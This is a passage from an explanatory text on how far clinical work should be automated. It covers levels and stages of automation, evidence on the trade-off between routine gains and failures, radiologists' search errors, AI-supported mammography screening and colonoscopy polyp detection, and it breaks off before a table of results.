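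The designer might therefore lower the program to level 5, so that nothing goes to the pharmacy until a doctor approves it. The designer would next consider the program's reliability and the harm that errors could cause. The program cannot avoid penicillin if Mrs Hale's allergy is missing from the record it reads, and a dose of penicillin could kill her. An unnecessary blood culture would do far less harm. The designer could reasonably let the program order cultures at level 6 and keep antibiotics at level 5, even though it places both orders at the same moment.

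The designer then has to check the new design against the primary criteria again, because it has its own problems. A doctor who clicks "approve" forty times a week may stop reading what is above the button, and the program would then work much as it did at level 6.

The procedure gives designers a useful list of things to check, but no way to combine them into an overall judgment. For example, it doesn't specify how much complacency is acceptable in exchange for a lighter workload. The criteria also omit how much say people have over their own work, which Niehaus and colleagues link to motivation, job satisfaction and health.

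The 2000 paper nevertheless describes the model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate. But Sheridan, one of its three authors, later argued that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". In the same comment, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected the design of large systems to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

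### Sorting 49 medical devices

In 2021, Australian researchers used the model to describe medical products. They found 49 devices that used machine learning, were for clinicians, and had FDA approval by February 2020. They classified each device by the latest of the model's four functions that it automated.

| Latest function automated | Devices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 4 | SubtleMR, which reduces noise in MRI scans |
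| Information analysis | 14 | IcoBrain, which measures the volume of brain structures |
| Decision selection | 29 | BriefCase, which flags scans with suspected bleeding in the brain so that radiologists can read them sooner |
| Action implementation | 2 | Caption Guidance, which captures a heart ultrasound when the picture is good enough |

They also sorted the devices by autonomy. With 23 "assistive" devices, the clinician had to confirm the output or make the decision. Another 12 provided "autonomous information", such as a measurement or a clearer image, for the clinician to use. The remaining 14 made "autonomous decisions" that somebody could act on directly. Most of these reordered the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. One, IDx-DR, checked for diabetic eye disease in primary care, where staff could refer patients to a specialist based on its result.

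Most of the devices had already reached the decision stage by function, but nearly half were classed by autonomy as leaving the decision to a clinician. This difference comes partly from the wording of the approval documents. Six devices reported whether a patient had a particular disease. The researchers classed all of them except IDx-DR as assistive, because the documents limited how far clinicians could rely on the result or made clinicians responsible for the final decision. A manufacturer could therefore move a device into the assistive group by adding a sentence to its label, without changing the software.

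Such a sentence also creates work, because somebody has to check the device's result, possibly by examining the same scan from the beginning. The researchers could not tell whether clinicians actually do this, because they studied intended use and not what happened in hospitals.

Two investigators classified every device independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.97 for autonomy but only 0.70 for function (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). Some devices could fit more than one function, which may explain the lower agreement. ProFound AI marks places on a breast scan that might be cancer. The researchers counted this as decision selection because the software determines which spots are suspicious, but the marks also support perception by helping a radiologist notice a sign. They counted Caption Guidance as action because it operates the ultrasound machine, but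 it only produces an image for someone to interpret. Classifying such devices differently could change the total of 29 considerably.

The counts are out of date. Of the 49 devices, 42 worked on images, and the sample predates medical software that uses large language models. FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had passed 1,000 entries by 2025. Sorting devices by their last function would also reveal less about a newer program that summarises a record, suggests a diagnosis and drafts the orders. The table would list it once, under its last function, although a mistake in the summary could be its most dangerous error.

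### Clinicians do not always work in order

One objection to a four-step model is that people do not think in four steps. People making recognition-primed decisions, like Klein's fire commanders, combine two of the steps. If a surgeon decides this way, software that analyses Mrs Hale's readings would support a step the surgeon has already passed.

Clinicians also return from later stages to earlier ones. Ordering a scan is a decision and performing it is an action, but the purpose of both is to gather information. Treatment can also be a test, since Mrs Hale's response to the first dose of fluid is evidence about what is wrong with her.

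Parasuraman and colleagues knew that the stages overlap in most tasks, and offered the scheme as a simplification for designers rather than a theory of the mind. The simplification is reasonable for describing machines. A pump implements an action whatever the nurse was thinking beforehand, and a designer can list what a product does at each stage without assuming that anyone goes through the stages in order.

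Dividing clinical work into stages works less well when the order of the stages matters, as it does in any ranking that treats automation of later stages as more automation. A program that orders a scan automatically ranks high because it makes a decision and carries out part of it. But the doctor may not have begun to explain the patient's condition, and the scan may give the doctor more to think about. A program that prescribes an antibiotic automatically would rank equally high, but it could end the doctor's thinking about the case altogether.

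### Levels in real workplaces

Some researchers think that dividing automation into levels is itself a problem. David Kaber examined the question in a journal article that drew commentaries from several specialists. EE World reports that he discussed the criticisms, among others, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. For example, if a doctor approves the wrong antibiotic at level 5, knowing the level is not enough to decide whether the doctor or the manufacturer is to blame.

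Kaber wanted to improve the levels, but Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, would consider abandoning them. They point to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written rigid levels into their policies for pilots. Several of these airlines found that the hierarchy did not exist in the cockpit, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently. These airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody did.

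A ward, like a cockpit, uses several kinds of automation at once, and no single level describes the combination. On the same night, Mrs Hale may have a pump that runs by itself, a monitor that sounds alarms and an order set that the doctor has to open. Giving each function its own level, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, would describe this better. Jamieson and Skraaning recognise this option but fear that it leads to a separate description of every situation, with no general predictions for designers to use.

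They also list practical questions on which they found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. When planning a highly automated nuclear plant, they needed to know whether operators should deal with one automated agent or many, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Similarly, a hospital that installs a sepsis alarm has to decide whether the alarm should go to the nurse, the doctor or both.

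Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns. In the 2021 talk, for example, Wickens simplifies the model by reducing the four stages to two, assessing the situation and deciding what to do, and by combining stage and level into one ranking, the degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes over a later stage. Wickens predicts that a higher degree will help more when the machine is right and do more harm when it fails. A meta-analysis of mostly laboratory studies supports this prediction.

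This is easier to use, and it gives designers the general prediction that Jamieson and Skraaning found lacking. But it combines deciding and acting, and in medicine people often catch mistakes between the decision and the action. A pharmacist can query a penicillin order for Mrs Hale only because the order and the injection are separate events.

Jamieson and Skraaning tested the prediction that more automation makes operators worse at handling faults. They studied professional crews in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, where software helped the crews work through procedures. More automation did not have the predicted effect, and it improved the crews' situation awareness on the researchers' measure. The researchers concluded that the prediction was of little use to designers of complex systems.

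Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, object that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect is a prediction about what happens when the automation itself fails, such as when a sepsis alarm is wrong. In the experiment, a valve in the plant did not close, but the software kept working. Working software may well help people deal with a broken valve, just as a working sepsis alarm may help when a patient deteriorates.

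Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what the current readings were. A doctor can know that lactate matters in sepsis without knowing a patient's current level. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings did fit the prediction. The test's faults are serious, but they do not show that the prediction is true, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its application to complex real work "remains an open issue".

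### Automation and control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) challenges the use of a single scale with the person in charge at one end and the machine at the other, which goes unquestioned in most of these disputes. He argues that such a scale leads designers to think that more automation must mean less human control. He uses separate scales for automation and human control, so that a design can be high on both.

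Shneiderman accepts the high automation and low human control of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators because there is no time for anyone to intervene. For complex and poorly understood tasks, designers should usually aim for high levels of both automation and human control. Automation can increase control, as when surgical robots let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

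Automation can go too far. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic flight control system that depended on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the system, and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, which is why some aircraft prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the wheels are on the ground. An infusion pump that blocks a tenfold overdose limits human control in the same way.

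Shneiderman extends this criticism to the four-stage model, arguing that it still implies full automation is the goal. This seems unfair, because complacency or loss of skill can be a reason to lower the level of automation under the model's procedure. Setting a separate level for each function also removes some of the apparent conflict between automation and human control. The surgical robot automates part of the operation stage while the surgeon still decides where to cut, so both automation and human control can be high.

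For a single decision, however, there is a real trade-off between automation and human control. An antibiotic order either needs the doctor's approval or it does not, and adding a second axis does not change that. The ten levels do leave out control that people exercise in advance. For example, a cardiologist programs the heart rate at which a defibrillator will respond. Nobody can intervene when the shock comes, but the cardiologist exercised considerable control when programming the device at the clinic a month earlier. Shneiderman's chart also leaves out this earlier control, since it places the defibrillator at low human control.

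Shneiderman argues mainly from examples, but Wickens offers some experimental support. Wickens thinks that highly automated systems can do less harm when they fail if they are transparent, meaning that they show what they are doing and why, along with the raw data they use. In an experiment Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the software made a recommendation that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a display that showed the traffic from the side, with its altitude, which their ordinary radar screen did not.

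The extra display made only a small difference while the advice was good. The first time the advice was bad, the controllers with the display coped much better, and they also knew more about where the aircraft were. Both groups had the same level of automation, so the display gave people a better chance of catching the software's mistake without reducing what it did for them. The experiment did not include a failure of less automated software, and Wickens acknowledges that the full comparison remains to be done.

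The side view helped the controllers because it showed altitude, the one thing they needed and could not see. The nearest equivalent on Mrs Hale's ward would be to show her penicillin allergy beside the recommended antibiotic. Thirty laboratory results listed under the drug's name would also be raw data, but a doctor with ten minutes to object might not find the one that mattered.

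## What happens when automation moves from informing to deciding

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs for patients like Mrs Hale. One flags probable sepsis. The other also recommends an antibiotic, which saves the doctor more work on most nights. The choice depends partly on how doctors cope when the software is wrong or stops working. Wickens's degree of automation, which combines stage and level into one ranking, comes with a prediction about how people cope with such failures. Researchers have tested that prediction mainly on students doing simulated tasks.

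### A ranking and a prediction

All else being equal, a program that recommends a single antibiotic has a higher degree of automation than one that lists three. A program that diagnoses sepsis and recommends a drug also has a higher degree than one that only diagnoses it.

The ranking has no units, so it cannot show how far apart two systems are, and some pairs cannot be ranked at all. For example, one program might make the diagnosis by itself but offer no treatment advice, while another leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then lists suitable antibiotics. The first program does more within its stage, but the second works at a later stage, so neither clearly has the higher degree of automation.

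More automation should help people do routine work better and with less effort, but make failures worse, because people who have been doing less of the task know less about its current state. Researchers call this prediction the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens and colleagues illustrate it with software that helps surgeons navigate the body during an operation. They expect more automated guidance to make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but to cause more trouble when it is wrong.

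### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They collected 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control and flying. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used ranks.

They first ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. They then ranked the same conditions by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. For example, if one of three conditions was significantly better than the other two, it got rank 3 and the others tied at 1.5.

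Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of conditions in which the more automated condition did better, minus the number in which it did worse, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. A tau of +1 means performance always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

Suppose three sepsis programs stop working. The first only diagnosed, the second also recommended treatment, and the third did both and placed the orders. Doctors who used the third program now do significantly worse than doctors who used the other two, who do equally well. In two of the three pairs of programs, doctors who used the more automated program do worse, and the remaining pair is tied, so Kendall's tau is −0.82 after correcting for the tie.

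Onnasch and colleagues calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do the task after the automation they have been using stops working.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no difference in 3, worse in 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5 |
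| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no difference in 4, higher in 2 |

The benefit to routine work is clear, but the evidence for the other effects is weaker. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of 0.031 for return-to-manual performance, 0.049 for situation awareness and 0.056 for workload. Two-tailed tests would double these p-values, and only the routine benefit would then be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

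The situation awareness result also combines different measures. Some experimenters assessed awareness directly, for instance by questioning people about the state of the task. Others recorded errors instead, and Onnasch and colleagues counted these as signs of poor awareness. The errors included following wrong advice and missing problems the machine had failed to flag, which together make up automation bias. But people can follow wrong advice for reasons other than poor awareness, such as seeing the contrary evidence but trusting the machine more.

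Ranking by significance also discards the size of each effect. An experiment with two conditions can only produce a correlation of −1, 0 or +1, so a small but significant difference counts as a perfect correlation. A large difference counts as zero if the experiment had too few participants for it to reach significance.

Designers need to know the size of these differences to weigh frequent gains against occasional losses. Suppose doctors using an antibiotic recommender choose a suitable drug for 97% of patients when the software is right and 50% when it is wrong. With a program that only gives the likely diagnosis, the figures are 90% and 80%. The recommender therefore does 7 percentage points better when it is right and 30 points worse when it is wrong. If both programs are wrong equally often, the recommender leads to more suitable choices overall as long as it is wrong for fewer than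 about 19% of patients. If its mistakes include recommending penicillin for people who are allergic to it, it would have to be wrong much less often to be the better choice. The meta-analysis does not provide real figures to replace these invented ones, because a correlation between ranks gives the direction of a difference but not its size.

### The line between analysis and action

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for what the experiments with the strongest trade-offs had in common. The strength of the trade-off seemed to depend on whether an experiment compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that made this comparison, the average correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with return-to-manual performance. Participants' expertise and the number of tasks they had to handle at once made no clear difference.

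On the ward, automation moves from informing to deciding when it goes from "probably sepsis" to "give this antibiotic". Onnasch and colleagues attribute the difference to the generation effect: people remember better what they have done themselves, which would help a doctor carry on if the program stopped. They therefore advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever an automation failure would be serious. They also doubt older advice that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

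The figure of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.82. The same three researchers ran both, with students as participants, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Onnasch and colleagues chose the comparison after seeing the data, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to be tested.

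One of the two experiments did not find the loss at the claimed boundary between informing and deciding. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Sometimes the oxygen or nitrogen supply developed a fault, such as a leaking valve. The student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Some students worked without help, and others had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student approved.

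All the aids improved performance and reduced workload. When the students had to go back to working by hand, problems emerged among those whose aid had carried out the actions. This matches the pattern in the invented sepsis outage, and the experiment's tau in the meta-analysis is also −0.82. Students whose aid had only recommended actions did not show the same difficulty, even though they had already handed over much of the deciding. The experiment supports the idea that more automation can lead to a larger drop in performance when people return to manual work, but here the drop appeared at the point where the software started to carry out actions.

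### When the advice is wrong

Better evidence for a line between informing and deciding comes from experiments in which the software kept working but gave wrong information. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001) reports one such experiment, in which Sarter and Schroeder had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond.

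Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots went wrong mainly by following the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment on command-and-control decisions in which wrong advice did the most harm when the software named a single best choice.

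Their own students did not follow this pattern. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids, and the degree of automation made no difference. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked every reading needed to expose the mistake, and participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to rely on it without checking.

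But checking did not always help. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found evidence that some people who followed wrong advice had noticed the contrary readings and discounted them, while others had looked at the readings without taking them in. A sepsis program that shows its raw data would let doctors check for errors, but they might still miss them.

A diagnosis can also influence treatment without mentioning it. If a program wrongly reports that Mrs Hale is probably bleeding, her doctor may order a transfusion and delay the antibiotic. The program has only given information, but its diagnosis suggests an obvious next step. This may explain why wrong diagnoses misled people so readily in the life-support task, where each fault had a matching repair.

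A more recent experiment, *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), found that people can keep their skills and awareness and still fail to notice when they need them. Participants in a submarine task tracked and classified nearby vessels. One group had no automation, one had software that recommended classifications, and one had software that made the classifications itself. Late in the task, the software started misclassifying vessels.

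Participants whose software classified the vessels for them showed no loss of situation awareness or return-to-manual performance compared with those who worked unaided, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. But they were less likely to notice the failure than participants who received recommendations, and immediately after it they classified vessels less accurately than the group without automation. Participants who received recommendations, however, did worse on the parts of the task that the software did not cover.

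### Experts in a control room

Most of these experiments tested people who had only recently learned the task. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argue that the results may not apply to professionals doing complicated work. Their main evidence is the nuclear plant experiment, in which more automation improved the crews' situation awareness and did not make them worse at handling a stuck valve.

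In Jamieson and Skraaning's study, each crew of three licensed reactor operators worked with four degrees of automation. During a routine test of the pressure relief system, a valve stuck open, and the operators were supposed to close another valve to block it. A new disturbance followed, then an automatic reactor shutdown, and the same fault caused trouble each time. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of automation on workload, but automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in the awareness scores.

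*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes two other nuclear experiments that did not show the predicted drawbacks. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of faults. But most participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the software. In a Norwegian simulator, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts identified 17 episodes in which the operators had probably lost track of the process, but closer analysis did not show the expected decline in performance. This was an exploratory analysis of an experiment with several other aims.

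The results for professionals in the 2014 meta-analysis are also inconclusive. Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four experiments that had not used students. The correlation between automation and routine performance was +1.00 for the pilots in icing, −0.82 for military personnel routing drones, and zero in the other two. The drone experiment had six participants and one of the experiments with zero correlation had three in each condition, and experiments this small can easily miss an effect.

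In 2024, Endsley largely sided with Wickens and colleagues. But she rejected their objection that the valve, not the software, had failed, because many real failures begin in the equipment around the automation. So the model's defenders disagree about what would count as a test of it.

Endsley had other complaints. The crews answered the awareness questions at the end of each scenario, by which time they might have worked out what had happened. After the first scenario they probably expected a fault. They had no competing tasks either, and earlier research suggests that automation reduces awareness most when people have something else to do. Endsley also cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, in 58% of which the crew had lost touch with the situation. The review shows that this happens to experts doing real work, but it cannot show whether it happens more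 often with more automation, because it leaves out flights on which highly automated systems worked or the crew recovered.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). With data from two more scenarios, their analysis had a statistical power of 0.94, and automation still had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews responded. They later denied that the crews had nothing else to do, since problems built up in parallel during each scenario. They also thought it unfair to criticise their measure of awareness when the meta-analysis itself included indirect measures. That is a reasonable point, but it does not show that the nuclear measure was a good one.

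Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "failure". *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) argues that definitions have been either too narrow or too broad to test predictions properly. Jamieson and Skraaning want to include cases in which the automation works as designed but a faulty sensor gives it bad data. A sepsis program that calculated correctly from Mrs Hale's false breathing rate of 16 would be an equivalent on the ward.

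The icing experiment comes closest to a test that both sides could accept. It used professional pilots, compared two degrees of automation, made the aid give wrong information, and found the predicted pattern. The meta-analysis recorded only the benefit in routine use, because the aid never broke down and there was therefore no result for pilots returning to manual control. With nine pilots in each group, the experiment is too small to establish the effect for professionals in general, but it is better evidence for a designer than the −0.90. It is still unclear whether the trade-off is large enough to matter in complex work.

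### From the control room to the ward

Automation in hospitals does sometimes fail completely. A network outage can make a sepsis program unavailable along with the record it reads, and some colonoscopists who got used to AI help have become worse at finding growths without it. Return-to-manual performance is the right measure for these cases. But wrong recommendations are more common in medicine than complete breakdowns, and they make different demands on the doctor.

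A doctor can usually see when a program has stopped working and knows to take over. But a wrong antibiotic recommendation looks the same on the screen as a correct one. The doctor must first suspect a mistake, then find it, and then overrule the software. A doctor who can choose an antibiotic unaided could still fail at any of these steps, so good return-to-manual performance does not guarantee safety.

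Software can also fail by giving no advice when it should. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* treats wrong and missing advice as separate errors, and associates missing advice with complacency. If a sepsis alarm stays silent while a patient deteriorates, the doctor has no recommendation to question, and may not be checking the patient's record because they have come to rely on the alarm to prompt them. An explanation of the program's reasoning would help with a wrong recommendation, but it would help here only if somebody opened it.

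The icing experiment is more relevant to wrong recommendations, and Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in medicine unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This extrapolates from the cockpit, where the pilots had to respond under time pressure. A doctor can often check the record or telephone a colleague, and a pharmacist may query the order. But the pilots could feel that something was wrong with the aircraft, whereas a junior doctor who has never seen a bowel leak may have no comparable warning that a program has missed one. Trials that give doctors wrong advice about patients are a more direct test.

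Doctors may also learn when to distrust a program. In most laboratory experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Failures on a ward are more likely to have a pattern. Staff might notice that a sepsis program gives too many false alarms soon after surgery, when pulse and temperature often rise for other reasons, and check its alarms more carefully for those patients. Or they might learn to ignore its alarms for all surgical patients, including Mrs Hale.

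Treatment advice is also hard to study because experimenters usually set tasks with a correct answer. A diagnosis of sepsis may eventually prove right or wrong, but a treatment can be reasonable under one guideline and not under another. SCCM and NICE, for example, differ on how much fluid Mrs Hale should get. If her doctor overrules a program that follows SCCM, a researcher counting overrides could not tell whether the doctor caught a mistake, made one, or preferred the NICE rule.

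## Support for perception: finding the relevant signs

Suppose the doctor sends Mrs Hale for a CT scan to look for a leak. The scan has several hundred images, each showing a thin slice of her body, and the only sign of a leak may be a few small bubbles of gas beside the join in her bowel. A radiologist has to find the bubbles before anyone can interpret them. Software can help by making the images clearer, marking suspicious places or moving urgent scans up the queue, but each of these corrects only some of the mistakes a radiologist can make.

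### How readers search an image and miss things

The radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine developed an influential account of how people read medical images, largely by recording readers' eye movements. In their account, an experienced reader forms an overall impression in the first second or so, comparing the whole image with a mental model of normal anatomy and identifying places that look different. The reader then searches the image more slowly, notices something that stands out from its background, and judges whether it is a sign of disease.

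The first impression seems to guide the search. When readers saw chest X-rays one segment at a time, they found no more nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) than on whole films, and they raised more false alarms.

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used eye-tracking to study why readers miss nodules on chest X-rays. They recorded where each reader looked and for how long, then compared this with the positions of the missed nodules. In about 30% of misses, the reader's gaze never came near the nodule, and they called these search errors. In about 25%, the gaze landed on the nodule only briefly, and they called these recognition errors because the reader had apparently not registered it. In the remaining 45% or so, the gaze stayed on the nodule for longer, and they called these decision errors because the reader had presumably noticed it and dismissed it.

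The radiologist reading Mrs Hale's scan could make any of these errors. They might scroll past the slices that show the join, or look straight at the bubbles without noticing them. Or they might see the bubbles and decide the gas is left over from the operation, which is a reasonable explanation three days after bowel surgery.

The division is less exact than the percentages make it look. An eye tracker records where someone looks but not what they think, and a long look could mean that something else nearby was puzzling. The cutoff between a brief look and a long one is also a convention, which later studies often set at about one second, and moving it would turn some recognition errors into decision errors. The term "search" can also be confusing, because the textbook chapter *Visual Search*, which draws heavily on Kundel and Nodine, uses it for the whole process, including classifying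 a lesion as benign or malignant.

The shares also depend on the kind of image. Diagnostic Imaging reports a study in which Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for 157 nodules on CT scans of the lungs. On average, the radiologists searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue. The radiologist who found the fewest nodules looked at 100 but detected only 47, so 57 of the 110 misses were search errors, a much larger share than on the chest X-rays. Across all the radiologists, 990 of the 992 correct detections were within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked.

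*Advancing Research on Medical Image Perception by Strengthening Multidisciplinary Collaboration* (Treviño, Birdsong and colleagues, 2022) describes a difference between chest X-rays and CT scans that may explain this. A nodule on a chest X-ray is often faint, but there is only one image to search. On CT the nodule usually stands out better, but it may appear on only a few of several hundred slices. A tired radiologist who scrolls too quickly can display every slice and wrongly feel they have examined the whole scan.

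Finding one abnormality can also interfere with finding others, an effect radiologists call satisfaction of search. If the top of Mrs Hale's scan shows a collapsed patch of lung that would explain her low oxygen, the radiologist may examine her bowel less carefully. In laboratory experiments, people also become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so they miss a larger share of them. According to Treviño and colleagues, researchers have since found the same shift among clinicians reading mammograms and cell samples.

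### What a clinician notices and a model's data omit

Readers also search better when they know which details matter. Lana Tikhomirov, Carolyn Semmler and colleagues (2024) emphasise this skill, called cue utilisation, in a paper on what medical AI leaves out. The University of Adelaide's summary of the paper, *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians*, defines cue utilisation as the ability to use information relevant to one's field. The skill lets experts pick out the essential features of a clinical scene quickly and accurately. For example, the brightness of a nodule on a mammogram may suggest a particular type of tumour. The symptoms listed on a request form can also affect how sensitive a radiologist is to certain features.

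If Mrs Hale's request form says "bowel surgery three days ago, possible leak", the radiologist knows to examine the join. A program that receives only the images lacks this information. At the bedside, the nurse can see that Mrs Hale looks unwell and hear that her pain has got worse, while a program that monitors her vital signs receives only numbers.

Tikhomirov and colleagues contrast clinicians with AI models that make decisions without context. That description fits a program that analyses a single image, but newer models can read request forms and notes alongside images, so the difference depends partly on which data the designer supplies. Even a model with access to the whole record cannot use an observation that nobody wrote down, such as a nurse noticing that a patient's pain is worse.

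Context can also mislead. A request form that mentions only a possible clot may draw the radiologist's attention to the lungs and away from the bowel. A program that does not use the form might then be useful because the doctor's suspicion would not influence its analysis.

Tikhomirov also points out that a model cannot question its dataset the way clinicians learn to question what others have taught them. If the people who labelled the training scans often overlooked small leaks, a model could learn to treat scans with such leaks as normal. The paper draws on existing research, so it gives reasons to expect such problems but does not measure how often they cause a missed diagnosis.

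### Clearer images, marks and sorting

Image enhancement makes signs easier to see, but the reader still has to find them. *Radiologic Decision Making And Physical Image Properties* (Kundel, 1978) defined conspicuity, a measure of how visible a nodule is. It combines the nodule's size, shape, contrast and edge sharpness, and divides the result by the complexity of the surrounding structures. Software can raise conspicuity by increasing the nodule's contrast or removing background noise. Sharpening the whole image may achieve less, because it also sharpens the ribs and blood vessels that help hide the nodule.

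Enhancement works best for recognition errors, in which the reader looks at a faint sign without registering it. It can also prevent some search errors, because a conspicuous object is more likely to attract the eye. It cannot help with a slice the reader skips, and it corrects a decision error only if the added detail helps distinguish between explanations. A clearer picture of the gas in Mrs Hale's abdomen would not necessarily show whether it came from a leak or from the operation.

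Software that marks suspicious regions does part of the searching for the radiologist. A box around the gas bubbles could correct a search error by bringing the radiologist to the right slice, or a recognition error by prompting a second look. It would help less if the radiologist had already seen the gas and judged it harmless, because the box shows only that the software flagged the gas as suspicious and adds no evidence about where it came from.

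Marks can also cause errors. Treviño and colleagues warn that readers may rely on them too much or learn to ignore them, and that software intended as a second reader should not be used as the first. A radiologist who searches the scan before turning on the marks has two chances to find the bubbles, but one who looks only at the marked places will miss whatever the software missed. A wrong mark may also bias the reader's judgement of the region inside it.

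Sorting cases by urgency mainly reduces delay. If software moves Mrs Hale's scan ahead of twenty routine ones, the radiologist reads it sooner but still has to find the bubbles. Sorting may also affect detection somewhat, because disease is more common among urgent cases and the research on rarity suggests that readers will be more willing to report it there.

The same effect could make sorting mistakes worse. If the software misses the bubbles, Mrs Hale's scan stays in the routine queue, where the radiologist reads it later and perhaps with less suspicion. When software only marks signs, the radiologist can still find an unmarked one at the usual time, but sorting determines when the radiologist first sees the scan.

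### The Swedish mammography trial

A large breast-screening trial tested marks together with a different kind of sorting, by how many radiologists should read each examination. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report results for about 106,000 Swedish women. They randomly assigned half to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and half to screening with AI.

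According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. The software therefore automated the allocation of radiologists' time and part of the search. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. The totals include cancers that came to light after screening. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results from the trial had already shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

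The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim, but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

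Screening with AI found about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than screening without it (6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000, calculated from the published figures), but interval cancers fell by only 2 per 10,000. Some of the gap between these two changes may be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, which in Sweden is usually 18 months to two years later, and others might never have caused symptoms. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are less certain to become dangerous.

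The trial tested the marks and the sorting together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The marks may have corrected search and recognition errors. The sorting may have helped by reserving the second radiologist for examinations more likely to show cancer, and a high score may have made both radiologists more suspicious. A hospital that bought only the marks might not get the same result.

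### Finding polyps and identifying them

Colonoscopy allows a closer comparison between stages, because doctors use AI for two tasks during the same procedure. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and examines the lining while withdrawing it. Detection software supports perception by drawing boxes around possible polyps on the live video. Characterisation software supports comprehension by predicting whether a polyp is an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, or something harmless. This prediction affects what the endoscopist does with the polyp.

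Detection software has the stronger evidence. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) combined 44 randomised trials. Two later reviews, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, give these results:

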